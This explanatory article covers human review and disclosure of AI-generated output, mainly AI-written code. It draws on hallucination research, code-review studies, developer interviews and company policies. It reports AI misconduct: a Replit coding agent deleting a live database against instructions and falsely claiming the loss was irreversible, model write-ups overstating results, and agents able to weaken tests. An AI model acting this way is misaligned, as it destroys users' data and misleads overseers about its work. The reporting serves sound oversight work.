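# Human review and correction of generative AI output, and telling users where it came from and where it fails

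## What does it mean to review AI output and to disclose its origin and limits?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or computer code in response to a request. Engineers who use it commonly take on two duties, human review and disclosure. In human review, a person examines an output before anyone uses it and can correct or reject it. In disclosure, whoever passes the output on tells recipients that a model produced it and what its known limits are. Both duties matter most in software, where models now write much of the code, and in the machines that software controls.

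### What the tools produce

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and code and generates new text or code in response to a prompt. A coding agent is a system built on an LLM that plans, edits files, runs tools and submits code changes with little step-by-step instruction. AI-written code is code that an LLM or coding agent generated, regardless of who requested it or later edited it.

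In an invented example, a company sells checkout software to online shops, and its developers ask a coding agent for a function that retries a payment when the first attempt fails. The agent writes the function and some tests, runs the tests, and opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change that others can examine before it joins the shared code. Its description reads, "Retries failed payments up to three times. Safe to call repeatedly." If a developer merges the pull request into the shared code, every shop gets the function with the next update.

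The code is tidy, but the function can charge a customer twice. Trying again does no harm when the bank has refused a payment, but sometimes the bank takes the money and its reply gets lost. The function treats the lost reply as a refusal and sends the request again. The agent's tests pass because they only simulate refusals.

### Why fluent output can be false

A hallucination is output presented as fact that is false or refers to something that does not exist. The claim "safe to call repeatedly" is one, and a call to a nonexistent library function would be another.

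Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucination to the two stages of model training. In pretraining, the model learns patterns from a huge body of text. OpenAI's plain-language companion to the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), points out that this text isn't labeled true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday can't be predicted from patterns.

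Kalai and colleagues prove that language models would make errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their proof relies on an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this task if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The model's error rate when generating text is then at least about twice its error rate when classifying statements. Both rates are high where there is no pattern to learn. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

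Post-training, which refines the model, should remove such errors, but it only partly does. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average, so guessing is better than declining to answer even when the chance is 1 in 365, as it is for a stranger's birthday. OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini ahead, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

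Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can get a higher reward than "I don't know." This damages calibration, the match between how confident a statement sounds and how often such statements are right. A reviewer therefore learns little from the confident tone of a pull request's description.

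Whether better training could end hallucination is disputed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of hallucination across all inputs. If the proof holds, the practical aim becomes to manage and disclose hallucination. OpenAI says hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The two positions are closer than they look, because Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch between the model and the true answer, which would seem to count "I don't know" as a failure too. A model that abstains avoids stating a falsehood, but someone still has to find the answer.

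The best models now decline to answer much more often than they used to. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall, deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals, so a guess raises the expected score only when it is more likely right than wrong. In early December 2026, the top model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% of the questions correctly. Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all questions. A model with 60 right answers out of 100 and a 4% rate would therefore have given one or two wrong answers.

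Better factual recall would not have fixed the payment function, though, because the developers asked the agent to retry "failed" payments and never said what counts as failed. Weisz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, distinguish flaws in the output, such as bugs and hallucinations, from mismatches like this one between what the user intended, what the prompt said and what the model produced. They expect the mismatches to remain even if technology removes the flaws.

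### What code review was for before AI

Programmers checked each other's code long before generative AI. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, dates the formal discipline to Fagan's 1976 paper on code inspections at IBM. Fagan's process consisted of planning, an overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up, and could take up to 3% of a project's total effort. Most teams now use a lighter process. Bacchelli and Bird popularised the name "modern code review" for it in 2013 and defined it as informal, tool-based and regular (quoted in *Code Review as Decision-Making*, 2025). On GitHub, a code-sharing site, it takes place in pull requests.

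Finding defects was the main motivation for code review in a survey of 165 managers and 873 programmers at Microsoft, cited in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025). It is less clear how well review does this. *Attitudes, Beliefs, and Development Data Concerning Agile Software Development Practices* (2019) repeats an older figure that peers routinely catch around 60% of defects. *The End of Code Review*, however, cites Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded that reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs", meaning deep logic errors. Bacchelli and Bird found that most review comments concern style, small improvements and questions about intent. These findings are probably compatible, since a count of defects may include many shallow ones. But the double charge is a deep defect, and human reviewers' record of catching those was already doubtful before AI.

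Review also spreads knowledge. A colleague who reads the retry function learns how the software takes payments and can repair it when the author is away. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) compares five studies and finds that they define "knowledge sharing" inconsistently. Knowledge sharing is also hard to separate from the other purposes of review, because a reviewer who explains a defect is sharing knowledge.

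*Code Review as Decision-Making* lists shared ownership of code and a trail of reasons for each change among the benefits that earlier studies found. A pull request records the author's name, the approver's name and what they said to each other. Responsibility is the part of review that changes most when the author is a coding agent. A human author can answer for the code a year later, but when an agent wrote it, only the person who asked for the change and the person who approved it can do so.

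Pointing out a problem doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) notes that a useful comment may lead to an incomplete repair, and that a later change may undo a good one. Suppose the reviewer of the payment function writes, "If the bank's reply gets lost, this charges the customer twice." The agent responds by attaching an identifier to each request, so that the payment provider can recognise a repeat and ignore it. But the new code generates a fresh identifier for every attempt, so the provider still treats three attempts at one payment as three purchases, and the reviewer sends the code back. The second revision creates the identifier once and reuses it, and adds a test in which the reply goes missing. The reviewer merges the change only after seeing this revision.

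### Two duties, and three things to disclose

Review checks and corrects output before it is used, while disclosure tells users where the output came from and where it fails. Neither can replace the other. A notice that AI helped write the checkout would not have protected shoppers from the double charge, because they cannot inspect the function. The reviewer tested the function only with card payments, so a shop that wants to accept bank transfers needs to be told that.

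Disclosure covers an output's source, nature, and limits. The source is the model it came from and the input that model received. The nature is whether a model generated it, whether anyone edited it, and who approved it. The limits are the conditions under which it may fail. Developers call the record of source and nature "provenance." In the payment case, the company would write two versions of this disclosure, a detailed one for its own developers and a brief one for the shops.

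| | Change record, for developers | Notice, for the shops |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Name and version of the coding agent, and the request it worked from | A coding agent wrote the retry feature. |
| Nature | The agent generated the function; a named engineer found the double charge, asked for two revisions and approved the second | An engineer reviewed the feature, had an error corrected and approved it. |
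| Limits | Tests cover refused cards and lost replies, with one payment provider; nobody has tested bank transfers | Do not switch on retries for bank transfers. |

Readers can learn from a label such as "made with AI" where the output came from, but not whether anyone checked it or what to watch for when they use it.

Limits also come at two levels. The company that develops a model can describe how the model generally fails, usually in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its safety tests. OpenAI's October 2026 system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, has a section on hallucinations. But OpenAI doesn't know about the shops' bank transfers, so only the people who built and reviewed the payment feature can disclose that limit.

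### When the software moves a machine

A cyber-physical system uses software to monitor and control physical equipment, such as a car, a robot or a production line. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Isaku and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts. Sensors measure physical conditions such as speed or temperature. A control unit runs the software that turns those readings into commands. Actuators carry out the commands by moving an arm or adjusting a valve, and a communication network passes data between the parts.

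In a chemical plant, the same retry function could cause harm that can't be undone. If it sends a valve the command "open ten degrees further" and the valve opens but the acknowledgement gets lost, the function sends the command again, leaving the valve twenty degrees further open. That could cause a spill, which can't be reversed the way a shop can refund a double charge. The reviewer also has more to check, because the software must meet strict time limits and work with many kinds of hardware.

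### Published statements of the two duties

In 2024, Weisz and colleagues at IBM set out six principles for designers of generative AI, each with four strategies, that cover both review and disclosure. To support review, they say designers should teach users to scrutinise outputs and to modify or reject bad ones. Designers should also slow users down at key decision points, for example by having them decide before they see the AI's decision. For disclosure, designers should explain what the system can and cannot do, identify source materials, make uncertainty visible and signal which content is AI-generated.

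One of their examples supports both review and disclosure. A prototype that translated code from one programming language to another highlighted the code about which the model was least confident, showing users what to check. Another example, GitHub Copilot, is now dated. At the time, this coding assistant put short suggestions into the programmer's editor, and the programmer pressed one key to accept and another to reject. Someone reviewing a coding agent's work now has to check a whole pull request.

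The IBM team had 18 design practitioners try out the principles on nine commercial products and had two product teams apply them in their own design work. This is a fair test of whether designers find the advice clear and relevant, but the team did not design it to measure whether users catch more mistakes.

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, drew up eight guidelines from company policies and government texts, then had a panel of experts and stakeholders vote on them. Under these guidelines, developers should tell users a model's intended use and limitations, but need not publish its architecture or the details of its training data. The model should indicate when its information is uncertain or speculative. Developers and organisations should be identifiable and accountable for what the model does.

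The guideline on human oversight requires oversight at all stages of a model's development, from design to deployment. This oversight can be indirect, as long as people can audit the process and remain accountable for it. Because the guideline covers the model rather than each output, a company could comply in full and still merge an agent's pull request that nobody had read.

Lu and colleagues present a research roadmap for using LLMs and similar models to build cyber-physical systems, covering each phase from requirements to maintenance. They call overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, "a key risk" because engineers may use generated code, test cases or design models without verifying them, and the errors then spread into safety-critical systems. They argue that hallucination makes this worse because it is hard to determine which outputs are reliable and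 which need further human review.

Lu and colleagues propose remedies that draw on both duties, as directions for research that they have not tested. They suggest that models explain and justify their outputs so that engineers can evaluate them critically, and that organisations set clear policies for use, validation and accountability.

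## Why have an expert check what a model produces?

Checking takes skilled people away from other work, so it needs a justification. The simplest is that generated code still contains mistakes. Code written by people does too, though, and comparing the two fairly is hard.

### Errors in AI-written and human-written code

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared 507,044 human-written functions with AI versions of the same functions. They took the human code from public GitHub projects and had three models rewrite each function from its description. They then checked every version with static analysers, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, added 280,518 functions in C, a language common in operating systems and embedded devices, bringing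 the total to 787,562.

The table gives the share of functions in which the analysers flagged at least one problem. The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, and gpt-oss-20B for C.

| | People | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, defects | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Java, defects | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| C, defects | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |
| Python, security weaknesses | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
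| Java, security weaknesses | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C, security weaknesses | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

Cotroneo and colleagues concluded that AI models are slightly better than people at Python and much worse at Java. The Java result comes entirely from DeepSeek-Coder; the other two models average fewer defective functions than people do. On security, all three models did worse than people in both languages. In C, however, human code had the most high-severity findings, mainly places where a program can write past the end of the memory set aside for it. The models made fewer of those errors but more timing errors, in which two operations interfere with each other.

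These counts probably make the models look better than they are. The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones, and Improta and colleagues think the missing code largely handles errors and unusual cases. Nearly half of the human defects in Python are violations of a single rule, against accessing another class's internal parts, which experienced programmers often break on purpose. Neither study tested whether the functions do what their descriptions specify, so the double-charging payment function might well have passed.

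The three models are also old enough that few teams would choose them today; GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023. Improta and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, 600 tasks on which the older models had done badly. Its code had 933 defects, compared with 947 in the human versions, and its functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java. But 30.2% of its functions had a security finding, compared with 22.7% of the human ones. The difference was clear in Python (28.0% against 15.5%), borderline in C and consistent with chance in Java. Much of the excess in Python was command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker's text run as a command on the computer.

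CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code-review tool, examined 470 whole pull requests from open-source projects for *Our new report* (2025). Of these, 320 showed signs of AI co-authorship, and the company assumed the other 150 were human work. It found 10.83 issues per AI pull request and 6.45 per human one. Logic and correctness problems were 75% more common in the AI group, and readability problems were more than three times as common.

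The breakdown in Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* gives reason for caution about CodeRabbit's figures. It lists 240 critical issues per 100 human pull requests and 341 per 100 AI ones. If the average human pull request contained 2.4 critical defects, open-source software would hardly work, so many of these "issues" are probably things CodeRabbit's tool flagged and nobody confirmed. Critical and major issues make up about 73% of the findings in AI pull requests and 77% in human ones, which doesn't support CodeRabbit's claim that severity escalates with AI. The AI pull requests had more problems of nearly every kind, in much the same mix. Part of that gap could come from AI pull requests being larger, because CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request and not per line. CodeRabbit doesn't name the models, and its post ends by recommending its own product.

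The old gap in ordinary defects is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. At least one strong model still had a security gap in May, but newer models have since replaced that model. Models still make errors. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from their workplace, the research group Epoch AI, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

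Teams already review code written by people, so they would still have a reason to review AI-written code even if it matched human code on every measure. They would only lose the reason to review it more strictly than human code.

### Why a good record is not enough

A team that has merged fifty good pull requests from an agent will be tempted to approve the next one without checking it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how far a high average can be trusted. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and asked each of 18 models every question six times.

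They scored the answers in two ways. The usual score is the chance that a single answer is right. The stricter score is the chance that a model gives four right answers to each of the four questions in a group, 16 in all. If a model answers a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all right is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. With five right answers out of six, this comes to 5/15, or one in three, although the single-answer score is 83%. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the group.

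The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single answers and averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. The gap widened quickly among lower-scoring models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 91% on single answers and 63% on the stricter measure.

Some drop is inevitable with 16 chances to fail. If the errors of the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had been spread at random, its score would have fallen from 97.8% for a single answer to about 70%. It fell only to 92.4% because its errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed all six times, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Asking again would reveal errors only on the second group.

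These results don't give a failure rate for coding agents, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already got wrong, included no programming, and traced 73% of the wrong answers to misreading images. Small error rates still add up in coding, though. If each of twenty pull requests has a 97% chance of being sound, and the failures are independent, the chance that all twenty are sound is 54%.

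A person can usefully check a model's work because people and models tend to make mistakes on different kinds of task. In a test by Kelly and colleagues, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64 across 19 kinds of task, so the kinds that people found hard tended to be easy for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right, while models struggled to count objects and read text in pictures. People were not more reliable than the best models, answering 90.8% of the basic questions correctly without tools, but a checker who makes different mistakes from the author can be useful even if the checker makes more of them. The questions were written to trip up models, which may exaggerate the contrast, and it may not hold for code.

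### A model's account of its own work

A reviewer usually starts with the agent's description of what it did. If descriptions were accurate, reading them might be enough.

Epoch AI asked models to invent a better way of training AI (Owen 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*; summarised under the same title by Owen and Bye 2026). It compared their results with a recent human method that the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both models' write-ups overstated the results.

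A test of two models on one research problem doesn't show how often pull request descriptions mislead. Research write-ups also leave more room for exaggeration than a statement such as "all tests pass", which anyone can check. But Epoch AI could check the claims against a known result. Most reviewers have no such result, so they have to examine the code and the test results themselves.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

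Whether code is correct often depends on facts that are not in the code. Peng and Wang (2025), in *Code Digital Twin*, call this tacit knowledge: why developers chose a design, what they gave up for it, and which odd-looking parts are there for a reason. Large systems accumulate a lot of this knowledge because most work on them makes small changes to existing code. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has grown more than tenfold in twenty years, to over 30 million lines.

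One of their examples is a business-management system with certain old modules that nobody should reorganise, because other software or a regulation depends on how they behave now. An agent told to tidy the code could produce a cleaner version that passes every test and still causes trouble for a customer. An engineer who remembers why the modules look that way would stop the change. CodeRabbit similarly suggests that models made the logic errors it counted because they miss rules that senior engineers have absorbed, but it did not test this explanation.

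The same difficulty appears when the missing knowledge is a sense of what counts as good work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days and a large computing budget to pursue the questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all of the engineering without help, but the papers' human authors rejected both results. The agents had misjudged the standard for publishable research, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their designs and drifted from their instructions. Because the code ran, it took someone who knew the field to identify these problems.

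This is an argument for a reviewer who knows the system. A skilled programmer in their first week at the company may know no more about the old modules than the agent does. A company can weaken the argument by writing that knowledge down. Peng and Wang propose a record for developers and models that links each part of the code to the reasons behind it and is updated along with the code. Their proposal is a research plan without trial results. Still, if the checkout company had specified in its request what counts as a failed payment, the agent might have written the function correctly the first time. Tacit knowledge is therefore a stronger reason for review in an old system with poor records than in a small new program.

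### Someone has to answer for the result

A coding agent can't be held accountable for its code, so a person or a company must be. It seems to follow that someone should understand the code before it is released.

A company can be accountable for code that none of its staff have read, just as it is for a faulty component bought from a supplier. Requiring a named approver doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the code either. An engineer who has to approve a hundred changes a day will take the blame for the bad ones without a real chance to stop them. Accountability is still a good reason to name someone for each change and to give that person the time to examine it and the authority to refuse it. How closely they should read depends on the risk. In some fields the law determines who is accountable, which a later section covers.

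### Two failures in 2025

Both of the following cases are public and well documented, and in both the organisation concerned acknowledged that AI was involved.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, an online programming service. Although he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, it wiped his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then generated a message falsely stating that the deletion could not be reversed, but Lemkin recovered the data.

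No one had to approve a destructive command before it reached live data, and Lemkin's written instruction was the only barrier. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one, make backups easier to restore, and add a mode in which the agent can discuss and plan but not alter anything. The first change is a technical barrier that works whether or not anyone is watching, so for some errors it is a better remedy than a more attentive reviewer.

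The other case is a report that Deloitte, a consulting firm, wrote for Australia's employment department under a contract worth about A$440,000. It covered the computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients. The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited works that do not exist, including a book credited to a colleague of his. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

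Anyone could have discovered that the works were missing by searching a library catalogue, but apparently nobody did so before publication. Rudge became suspicious without a search because he knew the field. In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version that removed the false references and disclosed the use of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it repaid the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the report's recommendations had not changed. The corrections fixed that one report, but they don't show whether Deloitte now checks references differently.

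Cases like these become public because they are embarrassing. They show that unchecked output can be costly, but not how often it is or whether reviewing everything would be worth the expense.

### When a review pays for itself

That depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that an output contains a serious defect, *d* the chance that the reviewer finds it, *L* the loss avoided by finding it, and *c* the cost of the review. On average, a review pays when

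*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose 5% of pull requests contain a serious defect, a careful reviewer finds 40% of those defects, each one found saves $20,000, and a review costs $100. The expected benefit of a review is 0.05 × 0.40 × $20,000 = $400, four times its cost. If a hurried reviewer finds only 4% of the defects, the benefit falls to $40, which is less than the review costs. With the other numbers fixed, the reviewer has to find at least 10% of the defects to break even.

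The table varies these invented figures. "Better model" means one that makes a fifth as many serious errors, and "plant" means a chemical plant where each defect found saves $2 million.

| | *p* | *d* | *L* | Benefit | Worth $100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 5% | 40% | $20,000 | $400 | Yes |
| Hurried review | 5% | 4% | $20,000 | $40 | No |
| Better model, careful review | 1% | 40% | $20,000 | $80 | No |
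| Better model, careful review, plant | 1% | 40% | $2,000,000 | $8,000 | Yes |

A better model can therefore make review a waste of money for ordinary code while leaving it well worthwhile for dangerous machinery. Automated tests can have the same effect. They remove some defects before the reviewer starts, which lowers *p*, and they may catch others afterwards, which lowers *L*, because *L* counts only losses that nothing else would have prevented. A later section considers how far tests or other models could replace the reviewer.

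The arguments for an expert mainly concern *d*. Someone who knows the system's history and doesn't rely on the agent's description should find more defects than someone who reads only the description. A later section covers measurements of how many defects reviewers find in practice.

The formula leaves out the benefit of what reviewers learn about the code and the time authors lose to false alarms. It also treats a 1% chance of losing $2 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $20,000, although the larger loss might bankrupt a small company. Such a company may sensibly pay for reviews that fail the test.

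Hurried reviews are also cheaper than careful ones. If skimming a pull request costs $30 instead of $100, its $40 benefit leaves a net gain of $10, compared with $300 for the careful review. In this example, a team that skims everything is hardly better off than one that reviews nothing.

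## How do developers review and correct AI-written code?

Developers do much of the work of checking an agent's code before the agent writes it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents professionally. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Thirteen of the developers had programmed for at least seven years, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. The interviews show what experienced users do and why, but the sample is too small to show how common each habit is.

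The researchers describe four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

### Before the agent writes code

Some developers list files the agent must never delete, forbid certain code libraries, or maintain a file of instructions that the agent reads before each task. One developer called this file "the most important asset". Others kept the default settings, and one had little choice because another team had set up the agent. Instructions also fail when the agent doesn't follow them, which is how Jason Lemkin lost his database.

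Next, the developer and the agent agree on a plan that covers the main components and how data moves between them. Developers split large tasks into pieces that they can test separately, and some write the crucial lines themselves. Smaller tasks are quicker to review later because they touch fewer files and leave fewer decisions to the agent.

Developers can find it hard to know how much detail to give an agent. One participant imagined a developer asking an agent to add a stop at T to a program that plans a trip from X to Y. The agent may write T into the route as a fixed stop, when the developer wanted a setting for how long the stop lasts. The request to retry "failed" payments also left details unstated.

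### Why few developers watch the agent work

Participants rarely watched an agent work, and when they opened its log they only glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks were small. The agent finished quickly, so it was easier to wait and read the result.

Watching the agent also had limited value. One participant estimated that the agent's explanations of its own reasons were wrong 10% of the time, though they always sounded confident. Another found that correcting an agent that had gone off course rarely worked, so it was better to stop it and start again. Participants relied instead on warning signs such as an unusually long run.

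Small tasks are a less convincing explanation now that agents work for longer. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI whose agents often spend more than six hours on one task, sometimes while the engineers sleep. Few people would watch a run that long either, so more depends on the limits set beforehand and the review afterwards.

### Reading the result

One participant opens the diff, a view of the lines added and removed, to get an overall impression of the change. He then reads the most important parts and leaves small corrections until last. Developers also run tests and try the feature by hand. If a pull request is too large to follow, GitHub advises reviewers to ask for a plan or smaller pieces before commenting.

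How closely developers read AI-written code depends on what it is for. One developer, whose code is part of a larger system, approves every line because his colleagues make decisions that rely on him knowing how it works. Another lets the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. Reading is slow because developers have only a superficial understanding of code they didn't write. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size.

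### Four shortcuts, and when they work

Participants used four shortcuts to save time. Two of the researchers first disagreed about whether these were risky habits or ways of coping, then agreed to call them imperfect but necessary. The study didn't measure how many defects developers miss when they use each shortcut; a later section covers experiments on that. The earlier payment function example shows where each shortcut is likely to fail.

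Several participants treated the agreed plan as a record of what the agent had done. Reading a plan helps developers check whether the agent has understood the task, and a mistake found at that stage is easy to fix. But the agent may depart from the plan. For example, a plan could specify one identifier per payment while the code creates a new one for every attempt. A reviewer would find the difference only by reading the code or running a suitable test.

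**Taking passed tests as proof** works when the tests cover the failures that matter and someone who knows the requirements has checked them. One participant argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. The approach fails when the agent writes both code and tests from the same misunderstanding, as happened with the payment function. An agent that can edit the tests can also make them easier to pass. As one precaution, Meta bars certain automated tasks with "test" in their names from merging changes without human review, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026).

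Some participants skim the code. One looks only at the name, inputs and output of each function and asks whether it is needed. Another has the agent draw a diagram of how data moves through a large pull request. These methods can reveal a missing or unnecessary component, but they are unlikely to reveal that a line creating an identifier is inside a loop when it should be outside. The diagram may also be wrong, since the agent made it.

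**Deferring to the agent on unfamiliar code.** One participant released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Deferring is reasonable when a mistake would be easy to notice and undo, or when the developer can check the doubtful part in the library's documentation. It is a poor choice for a payment feature, because developers are least able to notice errors in unfamiliar code.

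Another participant gives two agents the same prompt and trusts the answer more if they agree. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. But if they always fail on the same tasks, perhaps because the prompt was vague, both are wrong 10% of the time, so the second agent adds nothing.

### Three ways to correct the code

A developer who finds a problem can edit the code by hand, prompt the agent again, or discard the work and restart.

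A hand edit is the easiest correction to check because the developer knows which lines changed. But the developer has to understand the code first, which is why changing the font size took so long. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, cites a precedent for uploading automatic changes and manual edits as separate versions so that reviewers can tell them apart.

Prompting again takes less effort at first, but the agent may change code nobody asked it to touch, so developers feel they have to review the whole result again. If a full review takes 40 minutes, reviewing the original code and two corrected versions takes two hours. Reading only the differences between versions saves time after a small repair, but the reviewer must still check any code that depends on the changed lines.

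That saving disappears if the agent rewrites everything. Oxide, a computer company, therefore tells its engineers to mostly stop generating code once colleagues have begun reviewing it. If an engineer answers comments by regenerating the whole change, reviewers can no longer build on what they have already read.

Restarting makes sense when the approach is wrong, or when a long session has filled the agent's context window and it has started making changes nobody requested. The developer loses the good code along with the bad and has to review the new version from the beginning. Restarting wastes the least work before a colleague has spent time on the code. After that, a hand edit or a narrow prompt is usually better.

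After any of these corrections, the agent can still repeat the mistake in its next task. Lopopolo's team wrote no code by hand, so when an agent failed, the engineers asked what information or tool it lacked. They turned review comments into documentation or automatic checks. At first they spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, but they later gave most of that work to agents. The instructions also need upkeep. The team's single large instruction file went out of date and left less room for the task in the agent's context, so they replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that points to other documents.

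### Choosing the reviewer

An expert in a subject may not be good at evaluating a model's work on it. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. One of the researchers joined the team and observed its work for about 71 hours.

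Teaching experts supplied model conversations and helped the developers decide what counted as a good answer. The experts grew tired of repetitive tasks and struggled to design evaluation criteria because their knowledge of AI was limited. The team eventually combined expert input, developers' judgement and scores from an LLM. This was one small team, and its experts judged advice on teaching rather than code. Still, its experience suggests that a company should save its experts for questions only they can answer, and have developers help turn those answers into checks.

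To review the retry function, someone must know that a lost reply doesn't mean the payment was refused, as a payments specialist would, and someone must be able to tell whether the code handles the two cases differently, as a programmer could. If no one person can do both, the change needs two reviewers. *Running an AI-native engineering org* (Fung, 2026) describes a similar division of review work on the team behind Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. Agents check style, look for bugs and add tests. Lawyers judge legal risk, security specialists review security-sensitive code, and product managers and designers decide whether a feature suits its users.

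A reviewer also needs some independence from the author. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a developer asks Copilot's agent to write a pull request and then approves it, that approval doesn't count toward the required number. Otherwise one person could request a change and approve it with nobody else involved.

However, the second approver no longer has to be human. In September, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the required number of approvals. The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. For teams that want a person's approval, Anthropic recommends requiring approval from the "code owners" of each file and making sure they are all people. It also recommends cancelling approvals whenever the code changes, so that nobody's approval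 covers code they haven't seen.

### What companies require

Several organisations expect authors to review AI-written code before anyone else does. Chromium requires authors to review and understand all their code before sending it to others, and to be able to answer reviewers' questions. They should also flag any AI-assisted parts they are unsure about. Developers who submit code they don't understand risk losing their right to approve changes, and repeat offenders risk a ban. Oxide likewise says nobody should have to review AI-written code that the responsible engineer hasn't reviewed.

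Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, lists what an author should put in a pull request:

- what the change is for, in one or two sentences
- evidence that it works, such as test results or screenshots
- how risky it is and which parts AI generated
- one or two places where a person should look closely

He says the most successful teams have settled on this list, but gives no figures to show that it improves reviews. The list would probably have helped with the payment function, because the function's author would have had to show evidence that it was "safe to call repeatedly".

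Rules for approving AI-written code vary. Chromium requires two human reviewers with approval rights, and an author who has those rights counts as one of them. The Rust programming language project doesn't let an LLM's review replace a person's. At Google, AI generates 75% of new code and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

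Anthropic relies more on agents to review code. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of the company's merged code. Several agents review every pull request, each looking for a particular kind of problem. Anthropic reserves human review for regulated or critical code, and some codebases always require a person's approval.

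Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code, described the human role in code review at an event run by the technology publisher O'Reilly. For most pull requests, the reviewer skims for design problems and assumes that the code works. The author still has to understand every line and is responsible for the change, including any bugs found after release. Clinton says Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025, so they would have to read about eight times as much to understand every line.

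Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that an automated reviewer checks every pull request at OpenAI. They warn teams not to treat a clean result as a guarantee of safety. Lopopolo's team makes human review optional, and its agents often merge their own work. The team's product was an internal test version, so mistakes were easy to correct and waiting for a reviewer slowed the work. In a live shop, a mistake such as charging customers twice would be harder to correct. Lopopolo also cautions against assuming that the approach works without similar investment in tools.

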